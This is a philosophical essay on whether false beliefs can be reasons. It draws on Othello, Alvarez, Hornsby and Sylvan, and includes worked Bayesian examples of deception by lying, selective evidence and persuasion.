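Psychologism also describes Othello's thinking poorly. He asks himself what Desdemona has done, not what he believes. At the end of the play he despairs when he learns that Iago lied and that she was faithful. Alvarez points out that his despair would be puzzling if his reason for acting had been that he believed her unfaithful, because it is still true that he believed it. In another of Alvarez's examples, a man gets money from his cousin by saying he needs it for his rent, when he really wants a plasma television. When she discovers the trick, she learns that what moved her to give him the money was false, although it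 is still true that she believed him.

Facts about our own beliefs can sometimes be our reasons. *A Disjunctive Conception of Acting for Reasons* (Hornsby 2007) compares a woman and a man who each believe that someone is constantly following them. The woman calls the police, and her reason is that someone is following her. The man sees a doctor. He may suspect that he is paranoid, in which case his reason is that he believes he is being followed. Othello is like the woman, though he might have gone to a doctor if he had treated his own belief as the important fact.

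Jonathan Dancy, the best-known critic of psychologism, adds that it must be possible to act for a good reason. The lecture is a good reason for Ada to go into college, but if her motivating reason could only be her own state of mind, she could never act for it. Susanne Mantel replies on behalf of psychologism that a motivating reason need only correspond to the good reason. Ada acts for a good reason if the content of her belief matches the fact that favours going. This keeps a connection between people's motives and what justifies their actions, but it doesn't explain why Othello, asked for his reason, would talk about Desdemona and not about himself.

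Opinion has moved away from psychologism. Alvarez called it the dominant view in 2008, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, revised in 2024, calls it a minority view.

### No reason at all

Alvarez defends *factualism*, the view that all reasons are facts. If Othello's reason for killing Desdemona was not his believing that she was unfaithful, the obvious alternative is that she was unfaithful, which was false. Alvarez concludes that Othello did not kill her for a reason. He acted on an apparent reason, something he wrongly treated as a reason. The fact that he believed Desdemona was unfaithful is still a reason why he acted, in that it explains his action.

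Alvarez bases part of her case on how we talk. It sounds odd to say, "Othello's reason for killing Desdemona was that she had been unfaithful, but she hadn't been unfaithful." The philosopher Peter Unger called sentences like this inconsistent. But "Othello believed that she had been unfaithful, but she hadn't been" sounds fine. Alvarez infers that whatever follows "his reason was that" has to be true, as with "he knew that".

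She also wants the word "reason" to have one meaning. Most philosophers hold that only a fact can be a normative reason, the kind that bears on whether an action was a good idea. If a falsehood could still be a motivating reason, the kind a person acts on, then "reason" would seem to have two meanings. *Factualism* avoids this by holding that both kinds of reason are facts.

Othello's case is a problem because he acts on purpose. He has thought about what to do and could defend it if asked, unlike somebody who trips and knocks over a vase. *Reasonology and False Beliefs* (2007) asks whether philosophers who locate most reasons outside the agent should accept Dancy's claim that purposeful action is always done for a reason. A factualist has to reject that claim. Hornsby illustrates the problem with Sam, who sets off for Beech Street because Ann has mistakenly told him that the café where they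 are meeting is there. When a bridge collapses, there is a reason why it collapsed, but the bridge doesn't have a reason to collapse. Hornsby thinks that Sam surely does have a reason to go to Beech Street, even though Ann won't be there.

Alvarez replies that apparent reasons are enough to distinguish Sam from the bridge, since Sam treats something as a reason and acts on it, and a bridge can't do that. She compares reasons with evidence. Suppose the police arrest a man because they believe a witness saw him near the scene of a crime, but the witness saw somebody else. They have no evidence against him, but saying that they arrested him "on no evidence" makes it sound as if they picked him at random. "Othello killed his wife for no reason" is misleading in the same way. The reply works, though factualists must then accept that a sentence most people would call false is true but badly put.

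John Turri has objected that factualists confuse having no reason with having a bad one, when a bad reason is still a reason, as a blunt knife is still a knife. Alvarez answers with the case of Martin Lang, who paid £100,000 in 2005 for a painting of a nude that he thought was by Marc Chagall. In 2014 a committee in Paris declared it a forgery. For Alvarez, a bad reason is a real reason that other reasons defeat, but a false reason is not a reason at all, just as a forged Chagall is not a Chagall. On factualism, then, the car seller who misleads with the truth has given his customer a real reason, and the liar hasn't.

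A factualist can also look for a related truth that could serve as the reason. Stout suggests that if there was no bear, Sally's reason for running may have been a noise in the undergrowth. In Othello's case, the related truth would be that Cassio had the handkerchief. But Comesaña and McGrath, in *Having False Reasons*, raise a difficulty with the example of Bernie, who reaches for a glass at a party thinking it contains gin and tonic, when the bartender has forgotten the gin. There is a slice of lemon on the rim, but Bernie isn't reaching for the glass because of the lemon, and the slice might have been plastic anyway. Similarly, Othello kills Desdemona because of the affair he thinks the handkerchief proves, not because of the handkerchief itself.

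### A reason that is not the case

Supporters of the *non-factive view* accept Othello's answer. They hold that his reason was that Desdemona had been unfaithful, even though this was false. Drake recalls that this view seemed obvious to him when he first heard the question. His wife had just gone to a shop for a particular ice cream, which the shop turned out not to have. He thought that her reason for going was surely that the shop had it.

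Drake supports this with philosophers' definitions of motivating reasons. They describe a motivating reason as a premise that someone reasons from, as something he takes to favour an action, or, in Dancy's words, as "what persuaded him to do it". None of these descriptions requires the reason to be true. People often reason from false premises, and Iago's lies persuaded Othello. A factualist can grant this but reply that the descriptions are incomplete, because a consideration can persuade someone without being a reason, just as a forgery can fool a buyer.

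Comesaña and McGrath offer another argument, based on feelings. Bernie might say that he is glad the glasses contain gin and tonic. He is clearly glad about something, and he is much less glad that the drink *looks* like gin and tonic, so he seems to be glad that it contains gin, although it doesn't. They add that when someone is rationally glad about something, that thing is among his reasons for being glad. If so, some reasons are false. Alvarez could accept that Bernie is glad that the drink contains gin and still say that his reason for being glad is merely apparent. Comesaña and McGrath's main argument has a similar weak point. They say that a deceived person can act rationally only if he has reasons, while Alvarez thinks that apparent reasons are enough.

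They deal better with the odd sentence about Othello's reason by imagining a woman who turned down a job because she falsely believed she had another offer. It sounds bad to say "Her reason was that she had another offer, but she didn't have one." It sounds much better to say "Her reason was that she had another offer, which made perfect sense, except that the person who told her about it was lying." If "her reason was that" implied the truth of what follows, as "she knew that" does, the extra detail wouldn't help. Adding that someone lied to her doesn't rescue "She knew that John broke the vase, but no one broke it."

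Comesaña and McGrath conclude that when we state a person's reason, we usually *presuppose* that it is true, but the statement doesn't logically require it to be true. They suggest that the presupposition arises in two steps. Someone who says that the woman's reason was that she had another offer takes for granted that she believed she had one. People are usually right about whether they have job offers, so the listener assumes that she was right. Once the speaker mentions the liar, the listener can see how she could have been wrong and drops the assumption. The same account explains why we can say of Othello, "His reason was that Desdemona had been unfaithful. Iago had told him so, and Iago was lying."

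Alvarez allows that we can make sense of sentences like these. She thinks we hear them as reports of what Othello would have said, together with a note that he was mistaken. She may be right, but then the oddity is weaker evidence for factualism than it first appears. People differ on whether the sentences sound contradictory or just clumsy.

Drake thinks the most serious challenge to his side is a puzzle about explanation. If Othello's reason explains what he did, and only something that is the case can explain anything, then his reason must have been the case. In 2000, Dancy gave up the second premise and said that explanations of actions can cite falsehoods. Few philosophers followed him. By 2014 he held instead that what explains the killing is that Othello did it *for the reason that* Desdemona had been unfaithful. That statement would be true of Othello even though it contains a falsehood.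 Alvarez finds this almost as paradoxical as Dancy's earlier view. Drake argues that the puzzle depends on confusing being an explanation with contributing to one.

Supporters of the non-factive view can give a simpler reply using Alvarez's own distinction. If the fact that Othello believed Iago explains the killing, his motivating reason doesn't have to explain it, so it doesn't have to be true. Distinguishing the three roles therefore answers a leading argument for factualism, although Alvarez uses the distinction to defend factualism. She can still argue that "reason" should have a single meaning.

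The non-factive view does lead to some strange claims. Comesaña and McGrath think that a person can have a reason to do something when there is no reason to do it. They try to make this less strange by distinguishing two senses of "there is". Suppose scientists offer several explanations of the same observation, of which at most one is true. In one sense there are several explanations, because several have been offered, and in another there is only the true one. In the first sense, there is also a consideration that supports giving the cousin money, namely that he needs it for his rent, even though it isn't a fact. Alvarez replies that someone who says "there is a reason" is claiming more than that there is such a consideration. They are also claiming that the consideration is a reason, which is what the two sides disagree about.

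The cousin example fits Comesaña and McGrath's view better than the Othello example does. They describe reasons as considerations, true or false, that favour doing something. Someone's need for rent money favours giving them a loan, but adultery doesn't favour murder, even when it has happened.

### Knowing and merely believing

Hornsby thinks that we need both facts and beliefs to understand acting for reasons. Some reasons are facts that favour an action, and we state others by saying what a person believes. On her *disjunctive* account, someone who acts because he believes something either acts because he knows it, in which case the fact itself is a reason he acts on, or acts because he merely believes it. He may be unable to tell which. Othello merely believes, so Hornsby would say that he has a reason for what he does, although there is no reason for him to do it.

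Hornsby thinks knowledge matters here, not just truth. She imagines a skater, Edmund, who keeps to the edge of a pond because a normally reliable friend has told him that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend wants to keep him out of the middle and has no idea what the ice is like, but it happens to be thin. Edmund's belief is true and well grounded, but Hornsby denies that he stays at the edge because the ice is thin. The state of the ice had nothing to do with what his friend said.

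Edmund's friend is like the careless car seller, except that what the friend says happens to be true. Suppose that in *Othello* Desdemona was having an affair and Iago, unaware of it, made up the same story. Othello would have been right, but on Hornsby's account he would still have acted on Iago's story and not on the affair. The interrogators whom Ibbieta sends to the cemetery in Sartre's *The Wall* are in the same position. In her 2008 paper, Alvarez counts any true belief that moves someone as a motivating reason, so she would say that the interrogators had one. She adds that she would have to revise this view if acting for a reason requires knowledge.

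Philosophers disagree about whether a fact can guide someone who doesn't know it. Dustin Locke uses a well-known case in which a man drives through countryside full of fake barns, which are just painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. Many philosophers say that he doesn't know it is a barn, since he could easily have been looking at a fake. Locke argues that if the man drives towards it, the fact that it is a barn can still guide him. But the driver can see the thing he is right about, unlike Edmund, the skater in Hornsby's example, so someone could accept Locke's verdict and still agree with Hornsby about Edmund.

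Another objection is that a disjunctive account gets the number of reasons wrong. Stout considers a version on which, if Sally is right that a bear is chasing her, her reason is that it is, and if she is wrong, her reason is that she believes it is. She would then lack a reason when she is right that she would have if she were wrong. If she instead has both reasons when she is right, she seems to be justified twice over. But for Hornsby, the reason is usually *what* the person believes, not the fact that he believes it. When he knows it, what he believes is the same as the fact, so there is only one reason.

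Alvarez's complaint is harder to answer. An onlooker who knows what Sam believes can explain why he went to Beech Street, but it doesn't follow that what explains his going was a reason. Alvarez thinks Hornsby assumes that it was without showing it. Philosophers also disagree about whether Hornsby accepts false reasons; the Stanford Encyclopedia says yes and Drake says no.

Hornsby explains well how acting on a false belief is related to acting on a fact. Sam's false belief that Ann is at the café gives him a reason to go there only because her actually being there would have been a reason. We understand how people act on mere beliefs by first understanding how they act on facts. A lie depends on the same connection. Iago's story could move Othello only because Othello would have responded the same way to a real affair.

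### How much of this is about words?

These philosophers can all agree on what happened to Othello. Desdemona was faithful, and no fact favoured killing her. Othello believed Iago, which helps to explain what he did. When he deliberated, he treated the false claim that Desdemona was unfaithful as if it favoured killing her. The philosophers disagree about which part of this story to call his reason.

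Cunningham (2021), in *The matter of motivating reasons*, suspects that such disputes are only verbal. Cunningham applies a test from the philosopher David Chalmers, which bans the disputed word and checks whether the two sides can still state a disagreement. For example, a traveller misreads his watch and runs to the airport terminal, thinking he has fifteen minutes when he has an hour. Without the phrase "his reason", it is hard to find anything about his run that a factualist would affirm and an opponent would deny. Cunningham thinks that some common arguments for psychologism and the non-factive view do depend on a substantive picture of rationality, but that this picture is false.

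Alvarez denies that the choice of words is arbitrary. We could decide to talk about "false knowledge", but that would cause confusion, because there is no such thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the answer depends on what we take to be essential to reasons. A falsehood can be a reason if reasons only have to serve as premises in reasoning, but not if they have to settle what we ought to do or explain things. Ordinary usage may not decide the matter, since Turri's two experiments on the everyday concept of a reason for *believing* something supported counting both psychological and non-psychological items as reasons.

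The choice of view affects how we describe the target of a deceptive argument. On the non-factive view, Othello deliberates on reasons, though the deciding one is false. On factualism, he still deliberates, but what decides the matter for him only appears to be a reason. Hornsby's account is in between, since Othello has a reason but isn't responding to a fact. Psychologism has the strangest result, because it implies that Othello acts for a reason that isn't what he was deliberating about.

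None of this shows that he reasoned well, or that he wasn't responsible for the killing. It also supports the truth condition on persuasion less than we might expect. A factualist must say that the lying friend gave the smoker no reason to stop smoking, but can still say that the friend rationally persuaded her, as long as rational persuasion only requires the target to *treat* what she hears as a reason.

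## Can a deceived person still be reasoning well?

A lie gives a person false information to reason from, but she can still reason well from it. For example, a guest might drink poison because her host told her it was water. The facts count against drinking it, but it is hard to find a mistake in her reasoning. Many philosophers therefore distinguish between what a person has reason to do, which depends on the facts, and what it is rational for her to do, which depends on how things seem to her.

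The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, imagines falsely believing that his hotel is on fire. It may then be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to jump. Conversely, if a dangerous treatment would save someone's life but she doesn't know it would, she has most reason to take it, but it would be irrational for her to do so.

Sylvan (2015), in *What Apparent Reasons Appear To Be*, gives the example of a glass of lemonade with arsenic in it. The arsenic is a conclusive reason not to drink, even if the drinker has no way of finding out about it. But in that case she need not be irrational to drink it, because the reason isn't apparent to her. On this view, rational people respond to *apparent* reasons, whether or not those reasons are real.

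So a deceived person can reason well, but the view may count too many deceived people as reasoning well. Almost anyone who falls for an argument, however silly, thinks she has heard a reason. We can only tell a careful victim from a careless one if we know what makes something an apparent reason.

### What makes a reason apparent

Philosophers have given two standard accounts of apparent reasons. On the *de dicto* view, a consideration is an apparent reason for someone to do something if it appears to her *that it is a reason* to do it. On the *de re* view, the consideration must appear true to her and must be one that would give her a real reason if it were true, but she doesn't have to think of it as a reason. Parfit later adopted a version of the *de re* view, on which our beliefs give us an apparent reason when what we believe would give us a real one if it were true.

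Othello shows how the two views differ. It seemed to him that Desdemona's adultery was a reason to kill her, so on the de dicto view he had an apparent reason to do so. On the de re view he had none, because even real adultery would not have been a reason to kill her. On that view, he may still have had an apparent reason to leave her.

The de re view also suits young children and dogs, who seem to respond to reasons without having the concept of a reason. The de dicto view can require too much even of adults. Someone who knows that it has rained, and that the road is wet whenever it has rained, has an apparent reason to believe that the road is wet. On the de dicto view, it must appear to her that something counts in favour of *believing* this, so she has to think about her own beliefs, which a simple inference surely doesn't require.

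Sylvan declines to accept the de dicto view on these grounds but doesn't claim to refute it. Its defenders could say that a dog has the concept of a reason simply because it treats some things as reasons. Sylvan would rather not depend on this controversial claim. A dog may treat its owner like a vending machine even though the owner hardly seems to the dog to be one, so treating something as a reason may not require that it seem to be a reason.

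He rejects the de re view because he thinks it counts some things as apparent reasons that are not, and leaves out others that are. Suppose Jones knows a fact that logically entails a certain conclusion, but only the greatest logicians could see that it does. The fact is a real reason to believe the conclusion, and Jones is aware of the fact, so on the de re view he has an apparent reason to believe the conclusion. Yet if Jones drew it, he would just be guessing.

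The de re view also fails to count an apparent reason in another of Sylvan's cases. Some scientists have seen many things of kind F, and each appeared to be G. All of these appearances were illusions, and a law of nature guarantees that Fs are never G. The scientists now learn, correctly, that a new object is an F. It is reasonable for them to conclude that it is G, although what they have learned is a conclusive reason to think that it isn't. The de re view cannot count what they have learned as an apparent reason to believe that the object is G, because it is true but is not a reason to believe this.

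A deceiver could put someone in the scientists' position on purpose. For example, a car dealer could put green stickers on the cars that have failed inspection, then stage a week of demonstrations in which cars with green stickers seem to run well. A buyer who has watched them then takes a green sticker for a good sign. The sticker is real evidence that the car is bad, but she has learned from what she saw as well as anyone could.

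Sylvan's own account relies on *competence*, a disposition to treat considerations as reasons only when they would be reasons if true. A person has an apparent reason when a consideration appears to her to be true and her competence makes her feel drawn to treat it as a reason. A competent person can still fail in bad conditions, just as a colour expert can misjudge a colour without losing her skill when a trickster changes the lighting. The scientists are like the colour expert, while Jones lacks the skill that his inference would need.

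To reason well, a person must also use her general competence in the case at hand. Suppose Julia is good at drawing conclusions from evidence, except on one topic, where her bias leads her to a conclusion that her evidence happens to support. Sylvan denies that she has gained an apparent reason, because she didn't use her skill to reach that conclusion. A persuader who exploits her bias relies on her reasoning badly, even if everything he tells her is true, whereas one who lies to her about any other topic relies on her reasoning well.

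### Could the appearance itself be a real reason?

A merely apparent reason doesn't count in favour of anything, so it may seem odd to praise someone for responding to it. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord have proposed that rational people respond to real reasons even when they are deceived. Suppose a buyer believes a seller's lie that a car has never had problems. On their proposal, the fact that the car appears to her never to have had problems is a real reason to buy it.

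González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Rationality, Appearances, and Apparent Facts* that the proposal fails whether such reasons are weaker than ordinary ones, as Lord thinks, or just as strong, as Kiesewetter thinks.

Suppose first that merely apparent reasons are weaker than real ones. Lord replies that when someone is deceived, the reasons against acting are weaker too, so the balance stays the same. This reply works only if everything she is relying on is an illusion. González de Prado Salas considers a person whose sight is misleading but whose hearing is reliable. If she saw the reasons in favour of acting and heard the reasons against, only the reasons in favour lose strength.

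Most lies leave a person with a mixture of real and merely apparent reasons. A seller may lie about a car's record while the price is real. Suppose that a clean record would count 10 in favour of buying, that the price counts 8 against, and that a merely apparent reason has 70% of the weight it would have if it were real. The balance is then 7 to 8, and buying is irrational. If the price were also an illusion, the balance would be 7 to 5.6, and buying would be rational. So a woman whose whole life is an illusion would be rational to buy the car, but a woman deceived only about its record would not, even though everything looks the same to both.

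If appearances are as strong as facts as reasons for acting, other problems arise. González de Prado Salas thinks an appearance favours an action only if it is reliably connected to something that makes the action good. In a thoroughly deceptive setting there is no such connection. People would also be wise to always cite appearances when defending their actions, because "it appears to me that it is raining" is less likely to be false than "it is raining" and would be no weaker as a reason to take an umbrella. But someone who gives the more cautious answer sounds as if she is retreating to a weaker reason.

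He also points out that people can be reasonably mistaken about what supports what. Suppose Alice sees an electrical fire in her kitchen and has never learned that pouring water on one is extremely dangerous. She may be reasonable in treating the fire as a reason to pour water on it. But the fire is not a reason to do that, and neither is the fact that there appears to be a fire. The fact that water *seemed* to her the right response isn't a reason either, just as a community's faith in tea leaves doesn't make them a good guide to decisions.

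González de Prado Salas prefers to say that the deceived person responds to merely apparent reasons and deserves credit for her skill. If an archer makes a superb shot and a hidden magnet pulls the arrow off course, we still praise her. Similarly, a deceived buyer can judge the evidence well and still end up with a bad car.

Sylvan takes a different approach in a later paper, *Respect and the Reality of Apparent Reasons*, arguing that appearances can give us real duties. In his example, you have promised to be faithful to Kris. Kris suspects you, so Kris flirts with you in disguise, and you go on what you think is a date with a stranger. You have not cheated on Kris, since your date *is* Kris, but you have shown Kris disrespect. Sylvan thinks that a person who ignores apparent reasons likewise shows a lack of respect for reasons. A driver who drives off after a trusted mechanic falsely tells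 her that her brakes have failed has done something wrong, even though the brakes are fine. On either account, it matters how a deceived person handles her apparent reasons, even if none of them is real.

### Beliefs that fit together and beliefs that fit the evidence

People who say that someone reasoned well may mean that her beliefs fit together, or that she had good grounds for them. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, argue that these are different kinds of rationality, and call the first *structural* and the second *substantive*. Their example is Tom, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. The first belief is substantively irrational because all his evidence is against it. Tom also believes that he cannot fly, having tried several times and failed. That belief fits his evidence, but it makes him structurally irrational because it contradicts the other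 two taken together.

Tom's brother Tim believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he can fly too. Tim's beliefs are more coherent than Tom's, but Tim has one more belief that goes against the evidence.

Fogal and Worsnip adapt a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams to work out which reasons a person must respond to in order to be substantively rational. You want a gin and tonic and believe the glass in front of you contains one, but it contains petrol. In one version, a barman served it when you ordered a gin and tonic, and it looks and smells right. In the other, the glass is in a mechanic's garage, and its contents look and smell like petrol. In both versions, the facts count against drinking and your beliefs favour it. Only your evidence differs, supporting drinking in the bar but not in the garage. Since drinking seems irrational only in the garage, Fogal and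 Worsnip conclude that substantive rationality is best understood as responding to the reasons our evidence gives us.

John Broome argues that being rational is only a matter of coherence, and that ordinary speakers never use "rational" in the other sense. Fogal and Worsnip reply that people call flat-earthers irrational without checking whether their beliefs are consistent. They also point out that Broome himself writes that there is "nothing irrational" about a certain false belief because good evidence supports it.

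Coherence is therefore too low a standard for a deceived person, since someone who believes every advertisement she reads may have consistent beliefs. The guest at the start of this section meets the higher standard if she had good grounds to trust her host. Othello's case is less clear. Iago had a reputation for honesty, and Cassio did have the handkerchief. But Emilia, who attended Desdemona, swore to Othello that his wife was faithful, and he dismissed what she said.

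### A false premise and a bad inference

A numerical example of a car sale shows how a lie differs from a fallacy. Suppose 30% of the used cars on the market are sound. A buyer has good reason to think that sellers report a passed inspection for 90% of sound cars and 15% of unsound ones. A seller tells her that his car has passed. How confident should she be that it is sound?

Out of 1,000 cars, 300 are sound, and sellers report a pass for 270 of them. The other 700 are unsound, and sellers report a pass for 105 of those. So sellers report a pass for 375 cars altogether, of which 270 are sound, and 270 divided by 375 is 0.72. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

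0.30 × 0.90 ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 0.27 ÷ 0.375 = 0.72

The seller's statement should therefore raise her confidence from 0.30 to 0.72.

Suppose that this seller says the same about every car he sells. He would report a pass for all 1,000 cars, of which 300 would be sound, so his statement is no evidence that a car is sound. Anyone who knew his habits would have stayed at 0.30. The buyer is far too confident, but she made no mistake in her reasoning. She falsely believed that this seller behaves like the others, and given that belief and the evidence behind it, 0.72 was the right answer.

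This holds only if she had no reason to be suspicious. If she had heard enough about this dealer to think there was a 20% chance that he always reports a pass, she should have expected him to report one for 92% of sound cars and 32% of unsound ones. Her confidence should have risen only to about 0.55. If she ignored what she had heard and went to 0.72 anyway, her belief would still be consistent with her assumption that he was an ordinary seller, but her evidence would no longer support that assumption.

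A seller can commit this fallacy without lying. Suppose this seller is an ordinary one after all, and he tells her, "Nine out of ten sound cars get a report like mine, so there is a nine in ten chance that this car is sound." His starting figure is true, but he has confused the proportion of sound cars that get the report with the proportion of cars with the report that are sound, forgetting the 105 unsound cars that also get it. The right answer is still 0.72. It would be 0.90 only if 60% of the cars on the market were sound.

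If the buyer accepts 0.90, she has made a mistake that she could have found from the figures alone. Arithmetic could not have shown her that the other seller always reports a pass. That seller can deceive a buyer who reasons well, and he benefits when she gives proper weight to what she hears, because his lie would have no effect on someone who ignored evidence. The seller who uses the fallacy needs a buyer who makes the same mistake he did or doesn't check.

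The target's losses are a poor guide to which of these happened, because someone who reasons correctly can lose more than someone who falls for a fallacy. Suppose that a sound car is worth $6,000 to the buyer and an unsound one $1,000, and that she pays what she thinks the car is worth on average. If a fallacy raises her probability that the car is sound from 0.72 to 0.90, she pays $5,500 instead of $4,600, so the fallacy costs her $900. If she reasons correctly from the worthless report, she pays $4,600 for a car that is worth only $2,500 on average, so she loses $2,100.

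A critic might object that the contrast is artificial, because we can turn any bad inference into a good one by adding a false premise. We could say that the buyer who accepts 0.90 believes that if nine in ten sound cars get the report, then nine in ten cars with the report are sound, and her conclusion follows from that. But as Sylvan points out in discussing the de re view, people often follow rules of inference without holding any belief about them. Someone who learns that a car has neither a spare tyre nor a jack can conclude that it has no jack without first considering a general truth of logic. And even if the buyer did hold the extra premise, her only ground for it would be its resemblance to something true, whereas she had good grounds for what she believed about sellers.

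Alice's electrical fire is a more serious difficulty, because she is mistaken about what supports what and may still be reasonable. A buyer could be in the same position. Suppose a friend who teaches statistics, and has never misled her, checks the figures and tells her that 0.90 is correct. She then accepts the inference on trust, much as she accepts the car's record, and if her friend is lying, she is as much the victim of a lie as if he had made up the inspection. So a fallacious argument exploits bad reasoning when the target relies on her own judgement about a step she could have checked, but if she reasonably leaves that step to someone else, she can accept the fallacy and still be reasoning well.

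On Sylvan's account, competence matters more than effort, so a buyer who has never learned to handle figures like these and arrives at 0.90 hasn't reasoned well, even if she did her best. We may not want to blame her, especially if the seller chose the argument because he expected her to get it wrong.

### Accepting a reason without weighing it

People sometimes don't weigh a reason at all. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) suspected that people often respond to the form of what they hear and ignore its content. They tested this on 120 adults at a copying machine at the City University of New York. Just before each person put in money, an experimenter with either 5 or 20 pages to copy asked to use the machine first. The favour counted as small if the person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if the person had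 fewer.

In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, some people heard only the request, "May I use the xerox machine?" Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". A third group heard "because I have to make copies", which has the form of a reason but adds no information, since copiers are for making copies. The researchers reasoned that this empty reason should work no better than no reason if people were listening to the content, but as well as the real one if they were habitually agreeing to any request that came with a reason.

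| What the person heard | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| The request and "because I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| The request and "because I'm in a rush" | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but made no difference for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people had agreed to small favours automatically and had started to think when agreeing would inconvenience them.

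Other writers have turned this into a much stronger claim. In a 2003 article, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people accepted almost any statement with the general form of an explanation, but three quarters of the people who heard the empty reason for a large favour refused. The linguist Mark Liberman criticised Kahneman's claim in *Generalization and truth* on Language Log.

Even the result for small favours depends on very few people, since 14 out of 15 agreed in one group and 9 out of 15 in the other. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that this difference of 33 percentage points has a standard error of 14, so it is very uncertain. If we combine small and large favours, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. The claim that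 an empty reason works for small favours but not for large ones is also weakly supported, since the two effects differ by 33 points with a standard error of 19.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three studies at copying machines, with 82, 42 and 96 people. In the first, fewer people agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. The second and third studies did not reproduce the original result, though their conditions were not exactly the same. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous. Benassi and colleagues (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, found the original pattern of agreement,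 but also found that people were thinking in situations that were supposed to make them mindless. They argued that agreement is a poor measure of whether someone has thought about a request.

Most of the people who heard no reason still agreed to the small favour of letting a stranger with five pages make copies first, which is a decent thing to do whatever the stranger says. Someone might also take "I have to make copies" to mean that the copies are urgent. The experimenter asked for a favour and did not try to change anyone's beliefs, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who hear a false claim about a car and have thousands of dollars at stake.

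Still, some people at the copier plausibly heard "because", stepped aside and never took in the rest. If so, they did not agree for the reason the experimenter gave, since they didn't notice what it was. Even the form-only view would not count this as rational persuasion, because it requires the target to accept what she hears as a reason. The car buyer, by contrast, listened to the seller, and would have walked away if he had said that the car had failed its inspection.

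## Is it still rational persuasion when true statements are used to mislead?

A persuader can deceive someone without using a false premise or a bad inference. In an example from Mitchell and Douglas, Charles wonders whether a nearby shop is open. Daphne recently passed it and saw that it was unexpectedly closed. She wants him to think it is open but feels it would be wrong to lie. So she tells him that the shop is normally open at this time, that the sign in its window gives those hours, and that today is a weekday. She also points out that he has talked to several of the shop's customers today and none of them mentioned an unscheduled closure. All of this is true, and Charles concludes that the shop is open.

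Mitchell and Douglas count this as rational persuasion, since Daphne intentionally changed Charles's mind using only reasons that he recognised. They also think she has plausibly deceived and wronged him. She set out to give him a false belief, and if he walks to the shop she will have wasted his time. On some views of autonomy, he also won't be acting fully autonomously, because he misunderstands his situation. The wrong is only pro tanto, so a good enough purpose could outweigh it, such as getting Charles out of the house while his friends arrive for a surprise party.

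### Four tests out of ten

A numerical example shows how far true evidence can mislead. Suppose a merchant has paid for ten independent tests of whether his tea helps people sleep. Each test has a two in three chance of favouring the tea if it works and a one in three chance if it doesn't, so a favourable result doubles the odds that the tea works and an unfavourable one halves them. Four tests favour the tea and six count against it.

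A customer who starts at even odds and sees all ten results should double the odds four times and halve them six times:

1 × 2⁴ × (1/2)⁶ = 16/64 = 1/4

Odds of 1 to 4 correspond to a probability of 0.20. But if the merchant publishes only the four favourable results, and she believes there were no others, her odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Every result she has seen is genuine and her arithmetic is correct, so her only mistake is assuming that nobody selected the results.

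If she knew that he had run ten tests and published every favourable one, she could work out that the other six went against the tea and arrive at 0.20 without seeing them. Suppose instead she knows that he ran ten tests and always publishes exactly four favourable results if he has at least four. He will have at least four about 98% of the time if the tea works and about 44% of the time if it doesn't. His announcement should multiply her odds by about 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.69.

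| What the customer sees and knows | Her confidence that the tea works |
|---|---|
| She sees all ten results | 0.20 |
| She sees four favourable results and knows that the other six of the ten were unfavourable | 0.20 |
| She sees four favourable results and knows that he publishes four out of ten whenever he can | 0.69 |
| She sees four favourable results and thinks there were no others | 0.94 |

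With a larger budget, the merchant could run a hundred tests. Even if the tea were useless, he could expect about 33 favourable results to choose from, so the four results would be almost worthless as evidence.

### A judge who knows how the evidence was produced

A persuader can choose the evidence without deceiving anyone. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether a persuader can gain by controlling what a perfectly rational person learns, even when that person knows about the control. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put this probability at 0.3. Without evidence, the judge would always acquit. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time.

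The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. He decides which witnesses to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of these 60 people are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them. She acquits the other 40, knowing that they are innocent. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

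The prosecutor has influenced the judge without deceiving her. When she convicts, she correctly thinks there is a 50% chance of guilt. Her average belief in the defendant's guilt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30, which is the true proportion. Her average belief will match the true proportion in any investigation whose design she understands. If some results make her more confident of guilt, others must make her less confident, and the changes cancel out on average.

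The prosecutor's conduct is still harmful. The judge convicts 30 innocent people and reaches the right verdict in only 70 of 100 cases, which is no better than if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

The prosecutor in the example must report whatever his investigation finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a version in which he sees the result privately and can withhold it, but the judge can verify anything he does report. The possible outcomes are the same if she knows which investigation he chose, because she can treat his silence as a sign that he didn't like the result. So a persuader's failure to report everything he finds doesn't by itself explain ordinary deception like the tea merchant's.

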